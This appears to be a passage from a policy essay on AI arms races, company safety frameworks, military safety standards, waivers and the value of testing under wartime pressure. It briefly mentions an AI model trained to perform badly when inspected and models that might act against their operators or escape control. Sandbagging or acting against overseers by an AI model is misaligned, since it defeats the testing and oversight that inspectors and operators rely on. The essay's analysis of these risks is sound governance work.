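In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds the luck involved in real research, so a higher score only improves the odds of winning. How much it improves them depends on the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and about 65 per cent if it is 6. High decisiveness makes cutting corners on safety more worthwhile, so it usually makes a race more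 dangerous.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of publicity. Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer when the two sides discover that they are far apart, or more dangerous when they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger in most races, so public knowledge is safer than secrecy except when decisiveness is high. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge and secrecy were equally risky at a decisiveness of about 6.

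The historical cases fit the model, though they were chosen to illustrate it and not to test it. American fears of a missile gap led to a rapid build-up that the Soviet Union might have avoided by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. South Africa did the opposite and hid its nuclear weapons programme. It had six weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. In the atomic bomb project, decisiveness rose as the physics became clearer. In 1939 and 1940, when scientists on several sides were still publishing important results, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and it spent far more on speed. Some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had time even in this race to do calculations showing that this was improbable,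 though they were still uneasy at the first test in 1945.

One extension of the model fits war better than the original. In a race to invent something, perhaps only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but in a war both sides use the weapons they have, and the loser's faulty weapon can also start an escalation that nobody wants. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the loser's precautions matter too, both sides choose less safety because each benefits less from its own precautions.

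Better safety technology may not reduce accidents, because people may use it to take more risks. Drivers with seat belts, for example, may drive faster. Suppose engineers find a way to halve the rate at which drone swarms hit friendly troops. A commander could fly the swarm as before and have half as many accidents, or send it closer to friendly lines until the accident rate returned to its old level. In peacetime, many commanders would choose fewer accidents. When an enemy is attacking, flying closer may save more soldiers, and the enemy may have just done the same.

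Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager, Emery-Xu and others in which this kind of compensation can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The benefit remains when developers already get nearly all the performance they can, because they have little to gain by taking more risk. Small safety improvements may therefore help more with reckless developers than with moderately careful ones. Similarly, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidising the more safety-conscious developers does not reliably improve safety when they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

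### The owner's reasons to be careful

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. That assumption fits an AI that escapes all control, but many military failures are more local. An interceptor that fires on friendly aircraft mostly harms the army that bought it, so that army has a selfish reason to test it whatever the enemy does.

A small change to the two-team example, not made in the paper, shows that the assumption about who suffers from a failure is about as important as the assumptions about rivalry. Suppose the team whose system fails loses half as much as it would have gained from success, while the other team still gets nothing. Both teams then choose a safety level of 0.83 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If the loss equals the gain, both take full precautions.

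The risk of harm to itself may still not deter a company from unsafe development if the prize is large. In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster, but it raises the company's own risk of losing everything it has earned, including the prize. If neither company changes its choice during the game, two safe companies can expect 59 points each. An unsafe company with a safe rival expects 121.6 points if it avoids the loss, so unsafe development gives a higher expected score unless the risk of that loss exceeds about 51 per cent. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company expects only 5.4 points, and it would do better to copy the rival unless the risk exceeds about 92 per cent. These thresholds depend on the points the designers chose,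 but the gap between them suggests that a company may need far more reason to stay careful once its rival has stopped.

Armed forces have strong habits of caution, and they often accept extra weight or cost to get weapons that work in mud, in heat and under attack. But they also accept accidents as part of the job. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. Armed forces' self-interest also protects mainly their own side. An army that loses its own aircraft to a software fault will want the fault fixed quickly, but it may be slower to act if the same fault kills civilians on the other side of the front.

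In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig doubts that self-interest is enough to prevent accidents. He accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek better technology than its adversaries, above all to deter them, but deterrence does nothing to stop accidents. Rivals also tend to soon copy new technology, and Danzig expects them to spend less on safety. A country that stays ahead may therefore increase its own exposure to accidents, including those of other countries. Danzig thinks the United States cannot reliably estimate this risk, and he sees little and declining benefit in keeping people "in the loop". He recommends designing systems that fail less badly, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and helping opponents keep control of their own weapons.

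The last suggestion makes sense in the extended race model, where a rival's precautions protect both sides. It would work less well if the rival used the help to take more risk elsewhere, as commanders might with the safer drone swarm.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states. Long wars make every delay more damaging. If making an AI system reliably do what its operators intend also makes it slower or less capable, leaders may judge losing the war a greater danger than using a less reliable system. Governments short of trained staff may then give the system tasks that officials used to do, leaving fewer people able to notice its errors. But a failure in battle can be disastrous, so leaders may instead prefer weapons they understand, and a safer system might perform just as well. Kempkey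 and colleagues call the argument that war encourages haste plausible but highly conditional, and the link between these wars and loss of control over AI the most speculative part of their paper.

The evidence does not show which effect is stronger. A reasonable guess is that soldiers are cautious about visible faults that can kill them, and less cautious about faults that are rare or hurt other people. A gun that jams gets attention immediately, while software that misjudges one airliner in 100,000 may seem perfect for years.

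### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

AI companies face a commercial version of the same pressure, and some account for it in the published safety frameworks that govern how they develop and release models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a danger level it calls "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. But the April 2025 revision included an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

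OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In a separate document on legal compliance, published on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

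Under the condition about overall risk, a company could reasonably relax its refusal to help criminals with an attack if they can already get the same help from a rival's model, because refusing would protect few people. The argument is much weaker for a model that might act against its own operators, because another such model would add to the danger however many the rival had already released. The condition about staying more protective also limits the damage, because companies bound by it could lower their safeguards most of the way to the least careful developer's level, but not below it.

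Anthropic has changed more. It originally wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February. An executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

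According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but it turned some planned measures, including a demanding level of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to report regularly on overall risk and to match competitors' safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

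OpenAI would need a specific event, a rival's release, before using its exception, whereas Anthropic removed its pause in advance, based on a general view of how competitors were behaving. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards works in the opposite direction from a competitor clause, because a rival's improvement obliges Anthropic to improve too. However, each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. The pressure to deploy is also harder to verify for a company than for a base commander, because outsiders can inspect wreckage but not the customers, investors and influence over the industry that a company may lose by pausing.

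### Agreements to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two selfish firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

In one model, two firms each build an AI system, and each can see the other's progress and change its own speed at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the better system is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low, but at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, and the firms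 may race only because each expects the other to, even though both would earn at least as much by slowing down. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow ten percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety research would. If the risk of disaster is constant, both firms do better by slowing down together once that risk exceeds about 10 per cent a year.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Earlier models found that public knowledge can make a decisive race more dangerous, but in those models each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can use what it learns to gamble but not to reciprocate a rival's restraint. Rival states deal with each other for years, so openness between them probably does more good than harm,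 except perhaps when both are close to a decisive weapon.

An inspection system can therefore be imperfect, as long as it reveals cheating before the cheat gains a decisive lead. Annual inspections might be enough for a weapon that takes ten years to build, but not for software that an army can replace overnight.

Financial exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too fast, which gives people time to check whether a program has gone wrong. States have no regulator to impose such a pause, but they can agree on *confidence-building measures*, modest steps that make each side's behaviour easier to predict and need little inspection. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* suggests publishing information about test procedures, spending visibly on testing, and issuing joint declarations or codes of conduct. CNAS adds agreed systems for reporting accidents and common plans for handling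 them. An army that loses control of a drone near a border has its own reason to tell the other side, which might otherwise mistake the drone for an attack.

Limits on the weapons themselves are harder, because each side gains by cheating. An inspector can count missile launchers, but two drones that look identical may carry different software, one that follows a target a person has marked and one that chooses its own. A technician can change one into the other after the inspector leaves. Reading the code would help only if the inspector could be sure the drone would still be running it in battle, and doing so might also teach the inspector's government how to copy or defeat the drone. Performance tests may not show what a model can do, because a developer can train it to do badly when tested.

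*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything passing in and out. The second processor can sign a statement about the chip's work, for example that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model. If somebody opens the enclosure, it erases the secret key that makes those signatures believable. The owners could also set the processor to enforce rules, and make the chip stop working unless it receives an update every few months. The design would be public so that rival states could check it for hidden access.

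Such chips could let a government show that a powerful civilian model runs only in approved civilian data centres and not secretly in military systems. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but consider its use in weapons more speculative. Nobody has a good way to stop an army from swapping the chip for an ordinary one when war begins. The scheme would also cover only the most advanced AI, and a drone that follows a truck can run on much smaller hardware. The scheme is therefore better suited to agreements about training frontier models than to limits on the drones that attack the base.

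Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules, which the United States and Russia have both resisted. A commander deciding today whether to deploy an autonomous interceptor therefore has no treaty on such weapons to rely on, and even if one existed, could not be sure that an enemy would obey it.

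## Safety standards in an emergency: what can be waived and by whom

Because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, the base commander works under one government's rules. Those rules are more flexible than the phrase "safety standard" suggests. Most military equipment is dangerous even when it works properly, and no weapon could meet a standard that excluded every hazard, so armed forces seldom treat standards as pass-or-fail.

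They rely instead on two kinds of decision. *Risk acceptance* is a signed decision by an authorised official to use a system despite a known remaining hazard. A *waiver* is a formal decision by a named authority that a requirement does not apply in a given case. An official who accepts a risk has at least looked at the hazard, whereas waiving a test or a review may skip the step that would have revealed it.

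### Severity, probability and signatures

The US armed forces judge hazards with *MIL-STD-882E*, a Defense Department standard that dates from 2012 and was last changed in September 2023. A safety team lists the ways in which a system could cause an accident and gives each one a severity category:

- *Catastrophic*: a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million.
- *Critical*: a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
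- *Marginal*: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- *Negligible*: anything less.

The team then estimates how likely the accident is during the life of one item, such as one interceptor. The standard defines the probability levels in words and suggests numbers for them. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
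|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "Eliminated", covers hazards that can no longer occur.

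The level of risk determines who must sign to accept it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains that a separate Pentagon instruction names the officials. Under the department's long-standing rules, a programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, but a programme executive officer, who supervises several programmes, must accept Serious risks. High risks require acceptance by the service's acquisition executive, its most senior buying official. A user representative must also agree to any Serious or High risk. Since March 2007, officials have had to sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

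The table does not rule out use at any level of risk. A senior official may accept or refuse a High risk, and if the official accepts it, the interceptor goes into service with its fault on record. The most severe accident category is also broad. An accident that kills one soldier and one that destroys an airliner with 300 passengers are both classed as catastrophic, so the same person can accept the risk of either.

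Before anyone signs, the team is supposed to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the ways to do it. The best is to design the hazard out, followed by changes that make it rarer or less severe, then built-in safety devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last because they depend on tired people remembering them. For the interceptor, software that prevents it from firing into the helicopter corridor ranks above an order to switch it off whenever a helicopter is due.

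### An interceptor in the matrix

Suppose the hazard is that the interceptor mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone and shoots it down. The severity is catastrophic. Over the interceptor's life, about 1,000 friendly helicopters will pass within range. Testers have flown 300 such passes, and the interceptor never made the mistake.

The 300 clean passes do little to establish the level of risk. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, which here is 1 per cent per pass. At that rate the interceptor would fire on about ten helicopters during its life, which makes the accident Frequent and the risk High. The same 300 passes are also consistent with a true rate of one in ten billion, which would make the accident Improbable and the risk Medium.

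More testing can't establish in a reasonable time that the accident is Remote. The team would have to show that its chance over the interceptor's whole life is below 1 in 1,000, or below one in a million per pass. That would take about three million passes without a mistake.

Without evidence of how likely an accident is, somebody has to guess, and the guess determines who can accept the risk. A programme manager who judges the accident Improbable can accept the risk alone, but one who judges it Occasional has to ask the service's acquisition executive, who may question the request. The manager has a deadline and therefore a reason to be optimistic. The U.S. Air Force (2014) forbids programme offices to change the severity definitions, so they can't lower the risk rating that way. They may add their own numbers to the probability levels if the numbers fit the standard's wording, but this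 doesn't provide the missing evidence.

An enemy makes the estimate less reliable. Engineers can measure how often a worn bearing fails, but attackers who learn that the interceptor struggles near helicopters can make it fail more often by flying their drones along the helicopter corridor. Also, if 50 bases use the same software, a trick that works at one will probably work at all of them.

The standard states that the probability of software failure is hard to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data, so the team instead assesses how much control the software has. Software that can cause an accident before anybody can intervene is in the top category, and software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act is one category below. When the possible accident is catastrophic, both categories require the most demanding work: analysis of the requirements, architecture,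 design and code, plus in-depth safety tests. If the team leaves that work unfinished, the programme manager must either pay to complete it or seek acceptance of a High risk.

Sending the decision up the hierarchy when work is missing is a sensible way to treat ignorance, but it suits conventional software better than AI. An engineer can read the code that runs a trained neural network and learn almost nothing about when it will confuse a helicopter with a drone, because that depends on millions of numbers set during training. A team could therefore complete every task on the list and still not know when the network will make that mistake.

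One remedy is to assume the worst probability level that the evidence allows. For the interceptor that means High, at least until there is a *compensating safeguard*, a limit or check added because a normal requirement was not met. The no-fire corridor would be one, and testers could check it far more thoroughly than the image recognition because it depends on position rather than on how the software classifies an image.

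### Waiving the review of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons also need approval under a separate policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy are in both groups. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that tests were realistic and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it acts in unintended ways.

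The base's interceptor would probably not need a waiver to skip this review. The directive exempts weapons that defend an occupied installation against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at objects and an operator can stop them. The exemption would no longer apply if the commander sent the same machine across the front to find and destroy the trucks that launch the drones.

The one-sentence waiver clause allows any of the four officials who conduct the reviews to ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive their own reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The clause does not define urgency, set an expiry date or require the weapon to be reviewed later. Congress has required periodic reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, so legislators could still learn of a waiver.

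A waiver removes the check by senior officials, who would have noticed if somebody had skipped the tests or the legal work, but it leaves much else in place. The deputy secretary cannot use this clause to waive operator training, the requirement to design for human judgement, or the duty to test realistically, which applies to every acquisition pathway. Under a waiver, the senior officials no longer verify that a legal review has taken place. But a separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not cover, still requires the services to conduct one whenever they acquire or modify an autonomous weapon.

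The directive also openly accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than avoiding all risk by never firing, though nobody has specified those levels numerically.

Much military AI falls outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber operations or to *decision-support systems*, software that proposes targets, priorities or plans for a person to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. At present an army can adopt such software for urgent use without a waiver, because the directive does not require senior review of it.

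On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive, due by 3 September. No new text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have been working on their own rules. Hegseth's AI strategy shows why rules in a statute would be harder to set aside than rules in a directive.

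### The waiver board and the 30-day rule

The monthly board in the January 2026 strategy can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, which covers a very large share of the rules. Congress wrote the law that gives the independent test director a say over major programmes, so the board cannot waive it. The department wrote MIL-STD-882E, the autonomy directive and its own ethical principles for AI, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of all three. However, the autonomy directive reserves its own waiver for the deputy secretary, and it is unclear from the public text whether that reservation or the board's power would prevail.

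The board is useful because large organisations accumulate rules that nobody would write today. An engineer who needs six signatures to move a data set has a real grievance, and a central board can see that ten programmes are stuck on the same form. But the board can also treat a test requirement as one more obstacle, and its purpose gives it little reason to ask why the requirement exists.

The strategy's 30-day target for fielding new frontier models adds to the pressure, because it applies equally to office assistants and to software that helps choose military targets. A month may be plenty for an office assistant, but for a weapon it conflicts with the autonomy directive. Under that directive, a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review before development and another before fielding. A weapon that received a new model every few months could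 be under review almost permanently, or its owners could ask for a waiver each time.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, the strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. The term now includes using models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses, which concerns who controls the model rather than whether it works.

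### Two presidential memoranda

The update to the autonomy directive comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also replaced President Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The two memoranda differ mostly in what officials must do before switching a system on.

A framework issued with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum banned some uses of AI, such as removing people from the decisions that carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, it required agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these requirements for a particular system, but had to justify the waiver in writing.

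Trump's memorandum requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to carry out "rigorous" testing. This covers more systems than the high-impact list did, but the memorandum sets no thresholds and does not require testing to be complete before first use. Standard test methods and a joint risk strategy were to provide the details within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials review both before publication, and the test methods need be published only "where appropriate". A classified annex may contain more.

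Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both descriptions are fair to the public text, but how strict the new policy is depends on test methods that outsiders may never see. Demanding methods could give soldiers better-tested software than under the 2024 rules, but vague ones will let programme offices call whatever testing they have time for "rigorous".

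### The risk of inaction

In a memorandum of 5 November 2026, Hegseth also told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, quotes his promise that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

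Officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to delay. If an official approves a jammer and it interferes with an ambulance helicopter, investigators will want to know who signed. If the official says no and a drone wrecks a parked aircraft six weeks later, few people will connect the two. Keeping a record of delays corrects this bias by making the harm they cause visible.

Vincent mentions no matching duty to record the risk of action. Accepting a hazard under MIL-STD-882E does produce a signed document, and components must still send completed legal reviews to the department's lawyers. But those documents go to different offices and usually describe the equipment in general, not its use at a particular base on a particular night. The corrected memorandum also dropped a sentence that provided for a coordinated review before fielding. Vincent found no explanation for the change, and the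 Pentagon may have moved the review elsewhere.

Refusing will probably become more trouble than approving, because an official who refuses must create a record that goes to a task force whose job is to defeat drones, while one who approves has no comparable paperwork. The older urgent-need process handles this better because it makes officials weigh both dangers. The task force could copy it by adding one line to its form for the harm the equipment might do and the evidence for that estimate. Six months later, someone could compare both kinds of prediction with what happened.

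### What no official can waive

A defence secretary cannot suspend certain rules in the law of war that bind every state. Soldiers must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and may attack only military targets. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

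The duty to take feasible precautions already allows for emergencies, because several treaties define "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer planning a strike for next week must therefore make more checks than a crew with twelve seconds to stop a drone. But the crew is excused only from checks that cannot be done in that time. A no-fire corridor programmed beforehand takes no time during a raid, so a force that had time to program one and didn't will find it hard to use urgency as an excuse later.

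Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, also requires its parties to check, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but its defence department has required similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. The requirement is less secure in America because a defence secretary could rewrite the policy, although the rules that the review applies would still bind American troops.

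The legal review of a weapon depends on test evidence. A weapon is unlawful by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target. To judge this for an AI weapon, a lawyer needs testers to establish how often it picks the wrong object, in what surroundings, and whether the enemy can provoke the mistake. If officials shorten the tests but keep the legal review, the lawyer may have to approve a weapon whose behaviour nobody can describe. A cautious lawyer would then approve it only for places without civilians, which is a useful limit.

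The obvious argument against all of this is desperation. Some German writers before the First World War argued that extreme necessity overrode the laws of war. Judges at Nuremberg rejected that doctrine after 1945. They reasoned that the laws of war exist for exactly such moments, and that a law each side could drop whenever its position looked critical would not restrain anyone. Governments had also taken military needs into account when they agreed on the rules, so a commander who pleads necessity is counting those needs twice.

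Necessity can succeed as a defense when the rule itself makes an exception for it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic, retreating through northern Norway, had homes and other buildings destroyed across the region because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not pursue him in the way he feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, finding that he had honestly judged the danger to be urgent on what he knew at the time, even if he was wrong. It accepted no such plea for other crimes, including his part in the killing of hostages, and convicted him of them.

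Under the reasoning in the Rendulic case, a court would probably not condemn a commander compelled to deploy an AI system for believing, on reasonable evidence, that a threat was greater than it turned out to be. But that belief excuses the commander only where the rule leaves room for judgement. Using a weapon that cannot distinguish an apartment block from a launch site is unlawful even if the commander honestly fears a drone attack.

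### The British rules

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The directive applies five ethical principles, including reliability and human responsibility, to an AI system from the first idea to disposal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical risk, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level, similar to a High risk under the American matrix.

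The larger difference is in British safety law, which the ministry follows alongside JSP 936. The person responsible for an activity must reduce its risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever signs must hold the right rank and also show that any further reduction would take money, time or trouble far out of proportion to the benefit. Time is scarce under attack, so a British commander could justify putting the interceptor into service early, but would struggle to justify leaving out the no-fire corridor, which takes a programmer an afternoon to add.

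JSP 936 is ministry policy, so the ministry can amend it or make exceptions. It has existed for only two years, and there is little public evidence of how it works when British forces are in a hurry.

### Rules without staff

A requirement can lapse without anyone waiving it. GAO's October 2026 audit of how the Pentagon carries out its Responsible AI policy found that the staff who should support it were largely missing. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors they did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April.

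The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its officials had other priorities, and it still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes some of the effects auditors heard about. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn about other components' practices while building its own oversight. Separately, the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that companies revealed too little about their models.

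GAO also asked ten military components about one AI project each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the results. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified any operational risks. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. But nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

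Ten projects out of at least 378 cannot represent the whole department, but the timing shows that the waiver board did not cause these gaps. The components answered between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy created the board. When an office has no one to do the work, no one has to sign a waiver, so auditors lack the name, date and reason that a waiver would record. The department has agreed to write the charter and address the staffing.

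### Temporary exceptions

The best argument for waivers is that delays caused by safety rules can also kill people. In the earlier example, a repaired interceptor would prevent two casualties a month at the base. A three-month review would therefore allow about six more casualties, a net harm unless it revealed a fault serious enough to outweigh them. The reviewers would not have to face the people harmed by the delay. People writing rules in peacetime also cannot anticipate every war, and soldiers who have no lawful way around an unsuitable rule tend to break it and keep quiet.

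The danger is that exceptions become routine, as they did for the US Navy in Japan. Ships based there were in such demand that crews missed the training needed to renew certifications in skills such as seamanship, and commanders approved risk plans that let the ships sail anyway. Congressional auditors found that by June 2017, 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired, more than five times the share two years earlier. That summer two of those destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Investigators blamed several failures of seamanship and leadership, so the lapsed certifications were at most part of the cause. Each risk plan had probably looked reasonable to the officer who approved it, since the ship was needed and the last voyage had gone well.

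Expiry dates are the usual remedy, and American officials already use them in some cases. Equipment from the urgent-need process must be reviewed within a year. NSPM-11 lets agencies keep working with an otherwise barred supplier for at most a year at a time, and each exception must be reported to the White House within 30 days. The waiver clause for autonomous weapons has no such time limit or reporting rule, but the update that Trump ordered could easily add both.

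However, the Navy's certifications also had expiry dates, and the ships kept sailing after those dates passed. An expiry date changes behaviour only if it has a consequence. Nobody at the base would believe that the interceptor would be switched off on day 90, in the middle of a bombardment. A waiver could instead narrow the permitted use. For the first 90 days the interceptor might fire by itself anywhere outside the helicopter corridor. After that it would need an operator's approval for each shot, unless an official more senior than the one who signed the first waiver had read the record of its engagements and renewed the permission. The commander would then have a reason to collect the evidence that the missing tests should have provided.

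## How much evidence is enough when delay costs lives

A commander who fields a system early can gather the missing evidence while it is in use, but a flawed system may kill people. People can also die if the commander finishes the tests first, because a sound system protects nobody until it is fielded. The commander must therefore decide how much testing to require without knowing whether the system is sound. With a few estimates, the commander can work out roughly how much testing is worth the delay.

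### A worked example

Suppose a new defensive system will be useful for the next 12 months. The commander thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is sound, in which case it will save 10 lives a month. If it is flawed, it will cause 20 deaths a month for three months, until somebody notices the flaw and withdraws it. Testers offer a trial that catches 90 per cent of flaws and never fails a sound system. If the trial reveals a flaw, the force drops the system.

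The system has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it would save 120 lives over the year, and a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case it would cause 60 additional deaths. Fielding it immediately would therefore save 84 lives on average (0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × 60). A one-month trial would leave a sound system only 11 months in use, reducing the expected lives saved from 96 to 88. But it would also cut the chance of fielding a flawed system from 20 to 2 per cent, reducing the expected deaths from 12 to 1.2. The net result is 86.8 lives saved, slightly better than fielding now. If the same trial took three months, the net result would be only 70.8, and the commander should skip it.

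Now suppose that a flaw would instead cost 1,000 lives at once, before anyone could withdraw the system.

| Choice | Expected lives saved if a flaw costs 60 lives | Expected lives saved if a flaw costs 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Field now | 84 | −104 |
| One-month trial first | 86.8 | 68 |
| Three-month trial first | 70.8 | 52 |
| Never field | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of a flaw, L the number of lives a flaw would cost, d the share of flaws that the trial catches, and b the number of lives a sound system saves each month. Running the trial is better than fielding the system now if the trial takes less than pdL / ((1 − p)b) months. In the first case that is 10.8 / 8, or about six weeks. The limit gets shorter as the need becomes more urgent. If the attacks got worse, so that a sound system would save 40 lives a month, it would fall to about ten days.

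A long trial can be justified when a flaw would do irreversible harm. In the second case, where a flaw costs 1,000 lives, even a nine-month trial is better than fielding now or giving up. A more thorough trial can also be worth the extra delay. A three-month trial that caught 99 per cent of flaws would save 70 lives in the second case, compared with 68 for the one-month trial, but only about 72 in the first case, compared with 87.

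In the first case, the one-month trial is better by less than three lives, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The commander should field the system immediately if the trial would wrongly reject more than about 3 per cent of sound systems, or if crews could spot a flaw and withdraw the system after one month instead of three.

The answer also depends on who makes the estimates. A manufacturer who is 95 per cent sure that the system is sound would skip the one-month trial, while a sceptic who is 50 per cent sure would accept a delay of more than five months. If a flaw would kill civilians across the front line, a commander who gave their deaths half the weight of friendly deaths would also skip the trial.

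### What a small test can show

A short trial may catch far fewer than 90 per cent of flaws. By the rule for clean trials in the previous section, 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A system that failed in 10 per cent of engagements would pass 30 trials in a row about 4 per cent of the time (0.9 to the 30th power), so testers can only just rule it out. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need about 300 clean trials, or about 470 in total if one fails.

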